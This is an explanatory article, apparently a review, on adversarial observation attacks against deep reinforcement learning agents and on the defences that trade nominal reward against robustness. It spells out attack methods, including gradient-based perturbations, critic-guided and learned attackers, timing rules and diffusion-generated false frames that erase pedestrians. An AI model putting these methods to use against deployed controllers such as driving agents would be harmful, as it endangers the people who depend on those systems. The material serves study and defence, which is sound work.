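# Observation attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, and how defences trade reward against robustness

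## Reinforcement learning agents and what an observation attacker can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning agents use a neural network to choose actions, and they play video games, control simulated robots and drive simulated cars. A well-known weakness of neural networks is that a small, carefully chosen change to the input can produce a very different output. An agent's input is its observation of the world, and an observation attack changes that observation but not the true state or the environment's dynamics.

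Changes too small for a person to notice can make a winning agent lose every game. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained an agent that beat the computer 21–0 at the Atari game Pong in all 50 test games. When they altered each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, the same agent lost every game 0–21.

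Defences against observation attacks often lower the return an agent earns when nobody attacks it, so two scores matter for any agent. The nominal score is its return without an attack, and the robust score is its return under a specified attack of a specified strength. Much of the research on the subject tries to raise the robust score without lowering the nominal score too much.

### States, actions and rewards

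In one simulation, a reinforcement learning agent drives a car on a three-lane highway. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as the information the agent receives about that state, which may omit details. In this example, the state is the position, speed and heading of every vehicle. Once a second, the agent chooses an action, which can be to speed up, slow down, change lane to the left or right, or carry on. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number.

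The example is highway-env, a benchmark whose rules are given in the Farama Foundation's *Highway*. The car earns reward for speed and for keeping to the right, and loses reward for a collision. In the Farama Foundation's code for the faster variant, one second at 30 metres per second in the rightmost lane earns 1, and one second at 20 metres per second in the leftmost lane earns about 0.67. The second in which the car crashes earns between 0 and 0.33 and ends the episode.

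A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Most theory discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Published scores are usually undiscounted sums.

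The value V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, even if its policy would select a different action, and then follows the policy. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose the car is close behind a lorry, and its policy brakes nine times in ten and accelerates the tenth time. Braking gives an expected return of 20, while accelerating causes a crash and gives a return of 0. Then V is 18, the advantage of braking is +2 and the advantage of accelerating is −18. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. A problem with these ingredients, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, is a Markov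 decision process (MDP). Zhang and colleagues write it as the tuple (S, A, R, p, γ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward function, p the transition probabilities and γ the discount factor.

### How DQN and PPO agents choose and learn

Nearly all the experiments on observation attacks use one of two learning algorithms. Mnih and colleagues introduced the first, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs an estimated Q value for each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, it stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory and trains the network on random batches from that memory. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′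 is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Sampling from the memory breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps and lets the agent learn from rare events more than once. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replaced uniform sampling with prioritised sampling, which did better on 41 of 49 Atari games, and Zhang and colleagues use that version. During training the agent also takes a random action with probability ε, which is unrelated to the attacker's ε below.

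Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains the policy directly. One network outputs a probability for each action or, where actions are continuous, the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action. A second network estimates V. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes each iteration as running the current policy to collect experience, estimating the advantage A of each action taken, then updating both networks. The update makes actions with positive advantage more likely. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and h a small number. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − h, 1 + h)A), where "clip" limits ρ to the range from 1 − h to 1 + h. Once ρ has left this range in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the term being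 averaged. Without clipping, a single batch of data could change the policy too much.

An attack succeeds when the perturbation changes the action the agent selects. A DQN selects the action with the highest estimated value, so a perturbation that shifts the value estimates without changing which action ranks highest has no effect on its behaviour. Almost any perturbation slightly changes the action of a continuous PPO policy, so a success rate means little, and the useful measures are how far the action moves and how much reward the agent loses.

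### What the attacker may do

Write s for the true state, ν for the attacker's policy and z = ν(s) for the observation that reaches the agent. The attacker works within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change it may make to any component of the observation:

‖z − s‖∞ = max over i of |zᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε.

At each time step, the environment is in state s, but the attacker shows the agent z instead. The agent draws its action from π(·|z), and the environment computes the reward and next state from that action and s, not z. For example, if the gap to the lorry is 10 metres and the attacker changes the observed gap to 12, the car may accelerate with only 10 metres of road ahead.

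The agent observes z but needs to infer the true state s. The neighbourhood N(z) is the set of states within ε of z, any of which could be the true one. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use road signs to explain why the neighbourhood should be small. The agent may be unable to detect a changed limit on a speed-limit sign, so the neighbourhood includes that change. It leaves out a speed-limit sign changed into a stop sign, because that may be easy to flag by other means.

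Zhang and colleagues call this setup a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, written as the tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). The only new element is B, which gives, for each state s, the set B(s) of observations that the attacker may substitute for s. In their experiments, B(s) is the set of points within ε of s by the measure above. They assume that ν is a fixed, deterministic function of the current state alone. This assumption holds for many published attacks but excludes an attacker that changes its method midway.

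Their equation for the agent's value under a fixed attacker shows how little the attacker touches:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

It is the ordinary Bellman equation, except that the policy takes ν(s) as input instead of s. The rewards and transitions still depend on the true state.

The partially observable MDP, a standard model for imperfect sensors, does not fit observation attacks because it assigns each observation a fixed probability in each state, as for a noisy distance sensor. An attacker instead picks whichever observation is worst for the particular policy under attack.

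Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks on these agents by target: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Observation attacks are easy to confuse with the other types, and a defence against one type may not help against another.

- An attack on dynamics changes how the world responds, as ice on the road would. The usual model is the robust MDP, where the agent observes the true state but the transition probabilities may be the worst in some set.
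- In an attack on actions, the agent decides correctly and the car does something else, because somebody has tampered with the steering.
- An opponent in a Markov game, such as a driver who cuts in, changes the true state by moving in it, and both players observe that state correctly.
- Poisoning corrupts the rewards or other data from which the agent learns, so that the finished policy is bad even with perfect sensors.

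### Access and timing

A white-box attacker has the agent's network, including its weights, and can compute which change to the observation will alter the output most. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can build perturbations on a substitute network and rely on them to work against the agent too, as Behzadan and Munir did against DQN agents in 2017. Most evaluations of defences use white-box attacks. These give a pessimistic forecast of what a real intruder could do, but they are the sensible default for testing because a defence that works only while the agent's weights stay secret may fail as soon as they leak.

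The papers use "adversary" in two senses. At test time, the adversary is an attacker who tries to lower the return of an agent whose weights are frozen. During training, it is a tool of the defender, who perturbs observations so that the agent can learn to cope. The obvious way to do this works badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half the training steps of a PPO agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, its nominal score was 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

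More careful versions train the agent and an attacker together, but the agent may learn to handle only that attacker. Belaire and colleagues report that the score of one such method, PA-ATLA-PPO, fell on Hopper from 3,449 to 1,564 under random noise. WocaR-PPO, which trains without an attacker, scored 3,136 without noise and 3,242 with it. Belaire and colleagues are promoting a method that also trains without an attacker, so the comparison is not neutral, but a robust agent should at least withstand random noise.

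### The test beds and their scores

Three groups of simulated tasks carry almost all the evidence.

In Atari games, the agent observes images and chooses among a few buttons. In the Farama Foundation's version of *Pong*, each observation is an image of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour channels, or 100,800 numbers between 0 and 255, and the agent has six actions. The score is points won minus points lost and runs from −21 to 21. If pixel values are rescaled to between 0 and 1, a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most one step on the original scale.

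MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and in its tasks the agent must move a simulated body forward without falling over. In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the agent receives 11 numbers (heights, angles and velocities) and sets the torque at three joints for at most 1,000 steps. For each step it stays upright, it earns 1 point plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Standing still for a whole episode would earn about 1,000, and a score of 3,200 means hopping at about 2.2 metres per second for the whole episode without falling. Attack budgets apply to normalised observations, so 0.075 is roughly 7.5% of a component's usual variation and can't be meaningfully compared with a pixel budget.

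In highway-env, the observation lists the coordinates, speeds and headings of the agent's car and those nearby, and a typical attack slightly shifts the listed position of a neighbouring vehicle. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* explains that the reward deliberately omits any bonus for keeping a safe distance, so the agent benefits from doing so only because the car in front might brake. Keeping a distance should likewise help when a sensor reading might be false. Under the default settings of the fast variant, returns lie between 0 and 30. A slow car that never crashes gets about 20, and a score of 5 means the car crashed between the fifth and eighth second.

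The published driving scores call for some caution. Belaire and colleagues describe the aim as time spent in the fast lane, but the default reward favours the right-hand lanes. They also report 3.68 ± 35.41 for a DQN agent under one attack, but returns between 0 and 30 cannot have a standard deviation above 15. Either they changed the reward or 35.41 is not a standard deviation.

The table gives scores for agents with no defence. Zhang and colleagues measured all but the last row, which comes from Belaire and colleagues. The robust scores are those under a gradient-based attack for the Atari and driving tasks, and under the strongest of five attacks for the MuJoCo tasks.

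| Task | Agent | Budget ε | Nominal score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 1/255 | 21 | −21 |
| Freeway (Atari) | DQN | 1/255 | 34 | 0 |
| BankHeist (Atari) | DQN | 1/255 | 1,308 | 56 |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | PPO | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 |
| highway-fast | DQN | 3/255 | 24.9 | 15.7 |

Regularisation defences are meant to close the gap between the last two columns by penalising the policy during training whenever it acts differently on nearby observations. Critics, most forcefully Belaire and colleagues, object that attacks then succeed less often but still do great damage when they succeed. Maximin defences maximise the lowest value that any permitted perturbation could produce. Critics object that this makes the agent too cautious, which reduces its reward even when nobody attacks it.

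## How harmful perturbations are computed, for one step and for a whole episode

An attacker who wants to lower an agent's return searches the observations within ε of the true state s for the one that makes the agent act worst. There are too many to try them all. An Atari frame scaled down to 84 by 84 grey pixels contains 7,056 numbers, so even an attacker who only raises or lowers each one by exactly ε has 2 to the power of 7,056 candidates. Attacks differ in how they narrow this search and in how they define acting badly. Myopic attackers optimise each perturbation for the current step only. Long-horizon attackers plan their perturbations to lower the return of the whole episode, and may do less damage now to do more later.

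### Gradient attacks on agents that choose among a few actions

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses a gradient of the agent's own network to find a harmful perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it for image classifiers in 2014, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang et al., 2017) applied it to agents playing Atari games. A gradient lists how fast a network's output changes as each weight or input value increases. FGSM uses it to adjust the observation while keeping the weights fixed, the reverse of what training does.

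Against a DQN, the attacker first turns the Q values into probabilities, p(a|z) = exp Q(z, a) / Σ exp Q(z, b), where the sum runs over all actions b. Let a* be the action the agent selects when it sees the true state. The loss L(z) = −log p(a*|z) is small while a* has a clear lead over the other actions and grows as that lead shrinks. FGSM maximises a straight-line approximation of this loss around s:

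z = s + ε · sign(∇L(s)).

Every component moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

Tiny changes to pixels can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose the lead of a* over the runner-up has a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 with respect to each of the 7,056 pixels. With ε = 1/255, FGSM moves every pixel in the harmful direction and cuts the lead by about 0.28. If the pixels move by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the lead typically changes by about 0.003, 84 times less. Random noise is therefore a very weak test of an agent. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to an undefended Walker2d agent's observations, its score fell only from 4,620 to 4,480.

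The straight-line approximation gets worse as the observation moves away from s. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Zhang and colleagues use this version, which starts from z₀ = s:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + (ε/K) · sign(∇L(zₖ)), for k = 0, …, K − 1.

K steps of size ε/K add up to at most ε. With K = 1, the formula is FGSM. Other versions take larger steps, then bring any component that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, which is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps for the Atari scores given earlier. They also tried 50 steps on their most robust agents, and the scores did not fall further.

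FGSM and PGD both make the agent less likely to choose a*, but neither takes account of which action replaces it. Suppose the car behind the lorry can expect a return of 20 from braking, 19 from changing lane and 0 from accelerating. An attack that makes the car change lane instead of braking succeeds, but it lowers the expected return by only 1.

### Continuous actions, and why the largest change may be harmless

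A PPO agent that controls a robot outputs the centre μ(z) of a bell curve of torques, so there is no top-ranked action to overtake. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues maximises the difference between the agent's action probabilities at s and at z. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For bell curves of equal spread it comes to

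D(z) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ(s) − μⱼ(z))² / σⱼ²,

where j runs over the joints and σⱼ is the spread of the torque at joint j. A shift of 0.2 counts 16 times as much at a joint with a spread of 0.1 as at one with a spread of 0.4. There is one technical obstacle. At z = s the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero and gives the attacker no direction. Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search off that point.

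The attack's weakness is that D(z) does not include reward or value. Suppose a car with continuous steering and braking is close behind a lorry and the lane to its left is empty. One permitted observation makes the car swerve into the empty lane, which is a large change of action but barely reduces the reward. Another makes it brake slightly less hard, which is a small change but causes a crash. MAD chooses the first observation because it changes the action more.

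To find the second perturbation, the attacker needs a critic, meaning a network that estimates Q(s, a). It can then search for the observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest value:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · sign(∇Q(s, π(zₖ))),

where η is the step size, π(zₖ) is the action the agent takes on seeing zₖ, and the gradient is with respect to zₖ. The true state s stays fixed in the first slot because the environment responds to s, whatever the agent sees. Pattanaik and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, had computed the gradient with the perturbed observation in both slots. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful.

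This attack depends on the quality of its critic, and PPO does not train a suitable one because it learns only V. Searching for the observation with the lowest V(z) is a weak substitute, because it finds observations that resemble bad situations, which may not lead the agent to act badly. For example, an observation that resembles an imminent fall may prompt a step that does no harm in the true state. On Walker2d, this substitute left the score at 4,589 out of 4,620.

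The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack of Zhang and colleagues trains a new critic for the finished agent. Sarsa is an old algorithm for learning Q from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. The attacker runs the agent without perturbing anything, records its experience, and minimises

Σᵢ [rᵢ + γQ(sᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)]² + λ Σᵢ max (Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ))²,

where the maximum is over actions â close to aᵢ. The first sum makes Q satisfy the Bellman equation for the agent's policy. The second penalises a critic whose estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, because the slope of such a critic would send the search in the wrong direction. The penalty usually matters a great deal. Without it the attack brought the undefended Hopper agent down to 2,757, and with it to 779. Humanoid was an exception, where the critic without the penalty did more damage (716 against 1,036).

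Zhang and colleagues also tried a hybrid attack that minimises a weighted combination of the RS and MAD objectives. The table gives the scores they reported for undefended PPO agents.

| Attack | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | Humanoid (ε = 0.075) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Lowest V(z) | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
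| RS | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| RS and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

The Walker2d column is the clearest evidence that a large change of action need not be damaging. MAD reduced the score by 3% and RS reduced it by 80%, with the same agent and budget. A tester who used only MAD would have called this agent robust. On Humanoid the two attacks did almost equal damage, so the gap depends on the task. Perhaps almost any large change of torque topples the humanoid, while the walker can withstand the changes that MAD finds at this budget.

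### The attacker's own decision problem

Even Robust Sarsa is myopic. Its critic learns from episodes without an attack, so Q(s, a) predicts the agent's return if the attacker interferes once and then stops. An attacker who will interfere again at the next step should also consider which state the agent will reach and what the attacker can then make it do.

Suppose the attacker can make the car either brake for no reason, which reduces the agent's reward by 1, or drift closer to the lorry, which reduces it by 0.3 if the attacker then leaves the car alone. A myopic attacker makes the car brake, but a long-horizon attacker makes it drift, because from the closer position the same budget may be enough to hide the shrinking gap one second later and cause a crash, which loses the agent the reward from the rest of the episode.

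Zhang and colleagues prove that planning of this kind is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, provided the agent's policy stays fixed. The attacker has an MDP of its own. Its state is the true state s, and its action is the observation z that it picks from the permitted set B(s). Whenever the agent receives a reward r, the attacker receives −r. The next state follows the probabilities

p̂(s′|s, z) = Σₐ π(a|z) p(s′|s, a),

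so from the attacker's side the agent is just part of the environment. Their proof also has to keep the attacker within its budget. It does this by giving every observation outside B(s) a reward so low that an optimal attacker never uses one.

Standard results about MDPs then apply. There is always an optimal attacker, and it needs neither memory nor randomness: one fixed choice of z for each s is enough. The value that the agent retains against it satisfies

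V*(s) = min over z in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|z) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)].

This is the equation for the agent's value under a fixed attacker, with a minimum over observations in front. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess converges to the solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce that error to at most a hundredth of its initial size.

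The equation shows why Robust Sarsa (RS) falls short of the optimum. Even with a perfect critic, an RS attacker would in effect improve only once on an attacker that does nothing, whereas an optimal attacker results from repeating that improvement until nothing changes. Computing the optimal attacker exactly is practical only when a computer can list every state and every permitted observation, as in a small grid world. For Atari games and robots, the attacker needs either a rule of thumb for planning or a neural network of its own.

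### Choosing the moment to strike

Many attacks perturb every observation. But an attacker that wants to avoid notice, or can access the sensor only some of the time, has to choose which steps to attack.

Lin and colleagues introduced the strategically timed attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). It perturbs the agent's observations when the agent strongly prefers one action to the others, assuming that the choice matters most at those moments. In Pong, for example, the agent can move its paddle almost anywhere without harm while the ball is at the far side of the screen, but one wrong move loses the point when the ball is about to arrive. The paper also describes an attack that uses a generative model to plan a series of perturbations, luring the agent to a state the attacker has chosen.

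A recent attack by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, applies a similar timing rule to Q values. It computes the importance of a state as

ω(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where both the maximum and the minimum are over actions. If the attacker may only strike at a quarter of the steps, it strikes when ω(s) is in the top quarter of the values it has seen so far. With returns of 20 for braking and 0 for accelerating, the moment behind the lorry has an importance of 20. On an empty road, where every action leads to about the same return, the importance is close to 0.

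These timing rules use only the present state. In the critical point attack, which Jianwen Sun and colleagues published in 2020, the attacker predicts how the next N steps would unfold under different interventions and strikes when it finds one that would reduce the score enough. The attacker can therefore recognise the drift towards the lorry as dangerous before the gap has closed. Predicting further ahead takes much more computation, because Pong's six actions give 7,776 possible sequences of five actions and about 60 million of ten. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) vary the attack's strength by changing the number and length of the futures it samples.

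### Attackers that learn

The attacker can also solve its MDP by reinforcement learning. The direct method, SA-RL, trains a second network that takes in the true state and outputs a perturbation. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's weights, because it can learn from the rewards alone. Training is difficult because the output is large. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the attacker has to learn 111 outputs by trial and error, one for each number the agent observes, while the agent only has to set eight torques.

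*PA-AD*, the attack introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), combines a director and an actor. The director learns by reinforcement learning which way the agent's behaviour should change at each state, for example "more torque at the left hip, less at the right knee". The actor, which is not trained, uses the gradients of the agent's network to find the permitted observation that moves the policy as far as possible in that direction. The director therefore learns over the agent's actions (eight numbers for Ant, six for Pong) instead of the hundreds or thousands of components of the observation.

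This division combines the strengths of the earlier attacks. MAD is good at changing the action but doesn't account for which changes are harmful. The director chooses the change, and because it trains on whole episodes under attack, it can learn plans like the drift towards the lorry. In the MuJoCo experiments of *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, PA-AD reduced reward much more than random noise, MAD and Robust Sarsa did. It also beat SA-RL in most cases, by a wide margin on Ant, and it trained faster and depended less on the choice of settings. However, PA-AD needs access to the agent's network, so SA-RL remains the better choice for an attacker who lacks that access and faces a task with few observed numbers.

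A learned attacker is trained against a particular agent. When that agent's policy changes, the director's environment also changes and the attacker has to learn again, so training an agent against such attackers takes a lot of computation.

### How much damage undefended agents suffer

Belaire and colleagues ran myopic attacks and PA-AD on the same undefended PPO agents. The PGD attack took ten steps with a budget of 0.1, and the MAD attack had a budget of 0.15. They trained each PA-AD attacker for 500 episodes against the trained agent and do not state its budget. Each score is the mean over five agents, with 50 episodes per agent.

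| Task | No attack | MAD (ε = 0.15) | PGD (ε = 0.1) | PA-AD (budget not stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 | 1,491 | −27 | −388 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 | 680 | 730 | 427 |
| Hopper | 4,128 | 1,110 | 128 | 167 |
| Ant | 5,620 | 1,288 | 1,844 | −121 |

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A score near zero means it made almost no headway for its effort, and a clearly negative score suggests it often ran backwards. PA-AD produced the lowest score on three of the four tasks. On Hopper, PGD produced a score 39 points lower than PA-AD, but that gap is well within the spread of the results (±105 for PGD and ±93 for PA-AD).

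Under PGD, the HalfCheetah score has a mean of −27 and a standard deviation of 1,288, so results varied widely between runs. Comparing the columns does not rank the attacks fairly, because their budgets differ. MAD's budget was 1.5 times PGD's, yet it did less damage on HalfCheetah and Hopper, which is consistent with MAD not taking reward into account. On Walker2d, MAD removed 86% of the score with a budget of 0.15, but only 3% with a budget of 0.05 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The agents were different, but a larger budget probably helps a poorly targeted attack, since a large enough change of action does harm almost regardless of its direction.

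The damage in Atari games was as severe. The undefended Pong agent's score fell from 21 to −20 under MAD and −19 under PGD. In RoadRunner, a chase game, the agent's score fell from 42,970 to 18,309 under MAD and 10,003 under PGD. These budgets were far larger than necessary for Pong. A PGD budget of 0.1 lets each pixel change by about 25 levels on the original scale, but Zhang and colleagues reduced the score to −21 with a change of only one level.

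Driving agents lost less reward. In the fast variant of highway-env, the score fell from 24.8 to 13.6 under MAD and 15.2 under PGD. In a scenario where the car must merge into traffic, it fell from 14.9 to 10.2 under MAD and 10.4 under PGD. The observations in these tasks are short lists of positions and speeds, so an attacker has fewer numbers across which small changes can add up. Even a badly driven car also earns some reward every second until it crashes, which limits how far the score can fall.

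### Perturbations without a per-component budget

All the attacks described so far keep each component of the observation within ε of its true value. This restriction is odd for images, because a small ε allows faint noise on every pixel of a street scene but rules out erasing one pedestrian, which changes a few pixels a lot. Sun and colleagues show a frame from AirSim, a driving simulator, after a PGD attack with a budget of 15/255. The noise is plainly visible, but the pedestrians are still on the crossing.

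The restriction matters because some defences use a diffusion model to clean up observations before the agent acts on them. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images. In training, it learns to predict the random noise in images as more and more is added. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A defence can use the same model to remove an attacker's noise from an observation. This helps much less when the false observation is a clean picture of a different scene, because there is little noise to remove.

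Sun and colleagues therefore build their attack, SHIFT, on a diffusion model of their own. They train it on ordinary play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. At this stage the model knows nothing of the agent under attack, so one model serves for every agent in the same game. During an attack, three influences steer each noise-removal step:

- The history pulls the image towards a frame that could plausibly come next.
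- The agent's value function pushes it down the gradient of log Q(s, π(z)), towards images that make the agent take actions of low value in the true state. This is the criterion of the critic-based attack, applied to the generation of an image.
- An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, pulls it back towards realistic frames. The autoencoder has only learned from genuine frames and reconstructs unnatural ones badly, so its error measures how unnatural an image is.

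The attack has two versions, which follow different histories. SHIFT-O follows the true history and edits the current scene, for instance by removing the pedestrian in front of the car, so the agent drives on. SHIFT-I follows the false history that the agent has already seen, so it can build up an imaginary sequence in which the car has passed the crossing, and the agent drives on although the real car has not yet reached it.

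Once a pedestrian has vanished from the image, the true state is outside the neighbourhood N(z), so a defence that prepares for every state in N(z) no longer covers it.

Sun and colleagues tested five defences. SA-DQN is Zhang and colleagues' regularised DQN. WocaR-DQN estimates worst-case rewards during training, and CAR-DQN changes the error that training minimises. The other two use diffusion models. DMBP reconstructs the true state from the history of observations, and DP-DQN combines a denoiser with a policy trained to be pessimistic. The table gives mean scores over ten runs, with an attack at every step. Without an attack, an undefended DQN scored 21 on Pong, 34.1 on Freeway and 40.3 on AirSim.

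| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
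| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

SHIFT overwhelmingly defeats the defences on Pong, but results in the other environments only partly support the paper's claim that it breaks all known defences and lowers rewards by more than 50%. On Freeway, four of the five defended agents kept more than half of the 34.1 reward under SHIFT-O. On AirSim, the three defences without a diffusion model did worse than no defence. The main results omit the defended agents' scores without an attack, so part of that loss may come from the defences themselves.

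A comparison on Freeway shows how much the old restriction had protected DP-DQN. PGD, PA-AD and MinBest, an attack that lowers the network's output for the best action, all left its score between 29.0 and 30.8, even with a budget of 15/255. SHIFT-O lowered it to 21.8 and SHIFT-I to 10.6. Changing the action more often did less harm here too. Rotating the image by one degree changed the agent's action at 26.9% of steps but left a score of 27.2, higher than under SHIFT-O, which changed the action at 22.8% of steps.

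SHIFT can also attack at only a quarter of the steps, chosen by the timing rule above. Between attacks, SHIFT-O shows the agent the true observations. SHIFT-I must continue its imaginary sequence, so it still shows false frames but stops steering them towards bad actions. In the shooting game Doom, an undefended DQN scored 75.4 without an attack. With attacks at this rate, it scored 55 under SHIFT-O and −326 under SHIFT-I.

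These experiments assume a powerful attacker, with a clean copy of the environment to train on, the agent's policy, full knowledge of the defence, and the true state at every moment. The attacker's images can also be detected in ways that faint noise cannot. An agent that saw the true state even once would detect SHIFT-I's imaginary sequence, and an agent that checks whether its observations are consistent over time could detect SHIFT-O when a pedestrian disappears between two frames.

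## Regularisation, which trains a policy to act alike on nearby observations

An attacker who keeps observations within ε of the true state can do harm only by changing how the agent acts. Regularisation defences therefore penalise the agent during training for acting differently on observations in that range. Zhang and colleagues derived such penalties for three learning algorithms from a theorem about how much value an attacker can remove.

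### How much value an attacker can remove

The theorem uses the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions p and q over the agent's actions, it is

D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose the car either brakes or accelerates, and brakes with probability 0.9 when it sees the true state and 0.7 when it sees the attacker's observation. The distance is then ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

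Let δ be the largest such distance between π(·|s) and π(·|z), over all states s and all permitted observations z, and let M be the largest absolute reward for one step. V(s) is the agent's value without an attack and V*(s) its value against the optimal attacker. The theorem states that, for every s,

V(s) − V*(s) ≤ αδ, where α = 2M[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²].

For the proof, Zhang and colleagues treat the attacked agent as an unattacked agent with a different policy, π′(a|s) = π(a|ν(s)). They then apply a 2017 theorem by Achiam and colleagues that bounds the difference in value between two policies. Part of that difference is reward lost immediately because the action probabilities have shifted, and the rest is lost because the attacked agent reaches different states.

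A shorter argument gives almost the same constant. Imagine two copies of the agent that start in the same state, only one of them under attack. If the distance never exceeds δ, their random choices can be paired so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − δ. While they agree, they visit the same states and earn the same rewards. At each step they part with probability at most δ, and from then on their returns can differ by at most 2M/(1 − γ). Adding this up over all steps t gives

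V(s) − V*(s) ≤ Σₜ γᵗ · δ · 2M/(1 − γ) = 2Mδ/(1 − γ)².

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also derive this constant and show that Zhang and colleagues left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one step. The omission hardly matters at γ = 0.99, where correcting it raises the constant from 19,802M to 20,000M.

Both constants are very large. At γ = 0.99 every return lies between −100M and 100M, so no attacker can reduce any policy's return by more than 200M. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if δ is below about 0.01. If rewards are never negative, as in highway-env, the most an attacker can remove is 100M, and δ must be below 0.005. A car that brakes with probability 0.9 in some state would then have to brake with a probability between 0.895 and 0.905 on every permitted observation of that state, and its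 action probabilities would have to vary as little in every other state. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10M, δ would have to be about 0.0005.

A DQN always takes its top-ranked action, so the distance in any state is either 0 or 1. If the attacker can change the action in even one state, the bound is useless. Andam and colleagues prove a version that averages the distance over the states the agent visits when it isn't under attack. That version is informative for a DQN if the attacker can change the action in fewer than 1% of those visits, with later visits discounted. For most agents, the theorem gives a reason to make δ smaller but doesn't provide a usable guarantee.

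### Penalties for three kinds of agent

Zhang and colleagues add the penalty, weighted by λ, to the ordinary training loss. They replace the maximum over all states with a sum over the states in the training data, which is easier to optimise.

For PPO, they use the fact that the total variation distance is at most √(D(z)/2), where D(z) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the MAD attack. The penalty of their SA-PPO method is

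λ Σₛ max over z in B(s) of D(z).

Training therefore minimises the same quantity that the MAD attack maximises. To bring the distance below 0.01 this way, training must bring the divergence below 0.0002. For a robot with one joint, that means no permitted observation may shift the mean of the torque distribution by more than 2% of its standard deviation.

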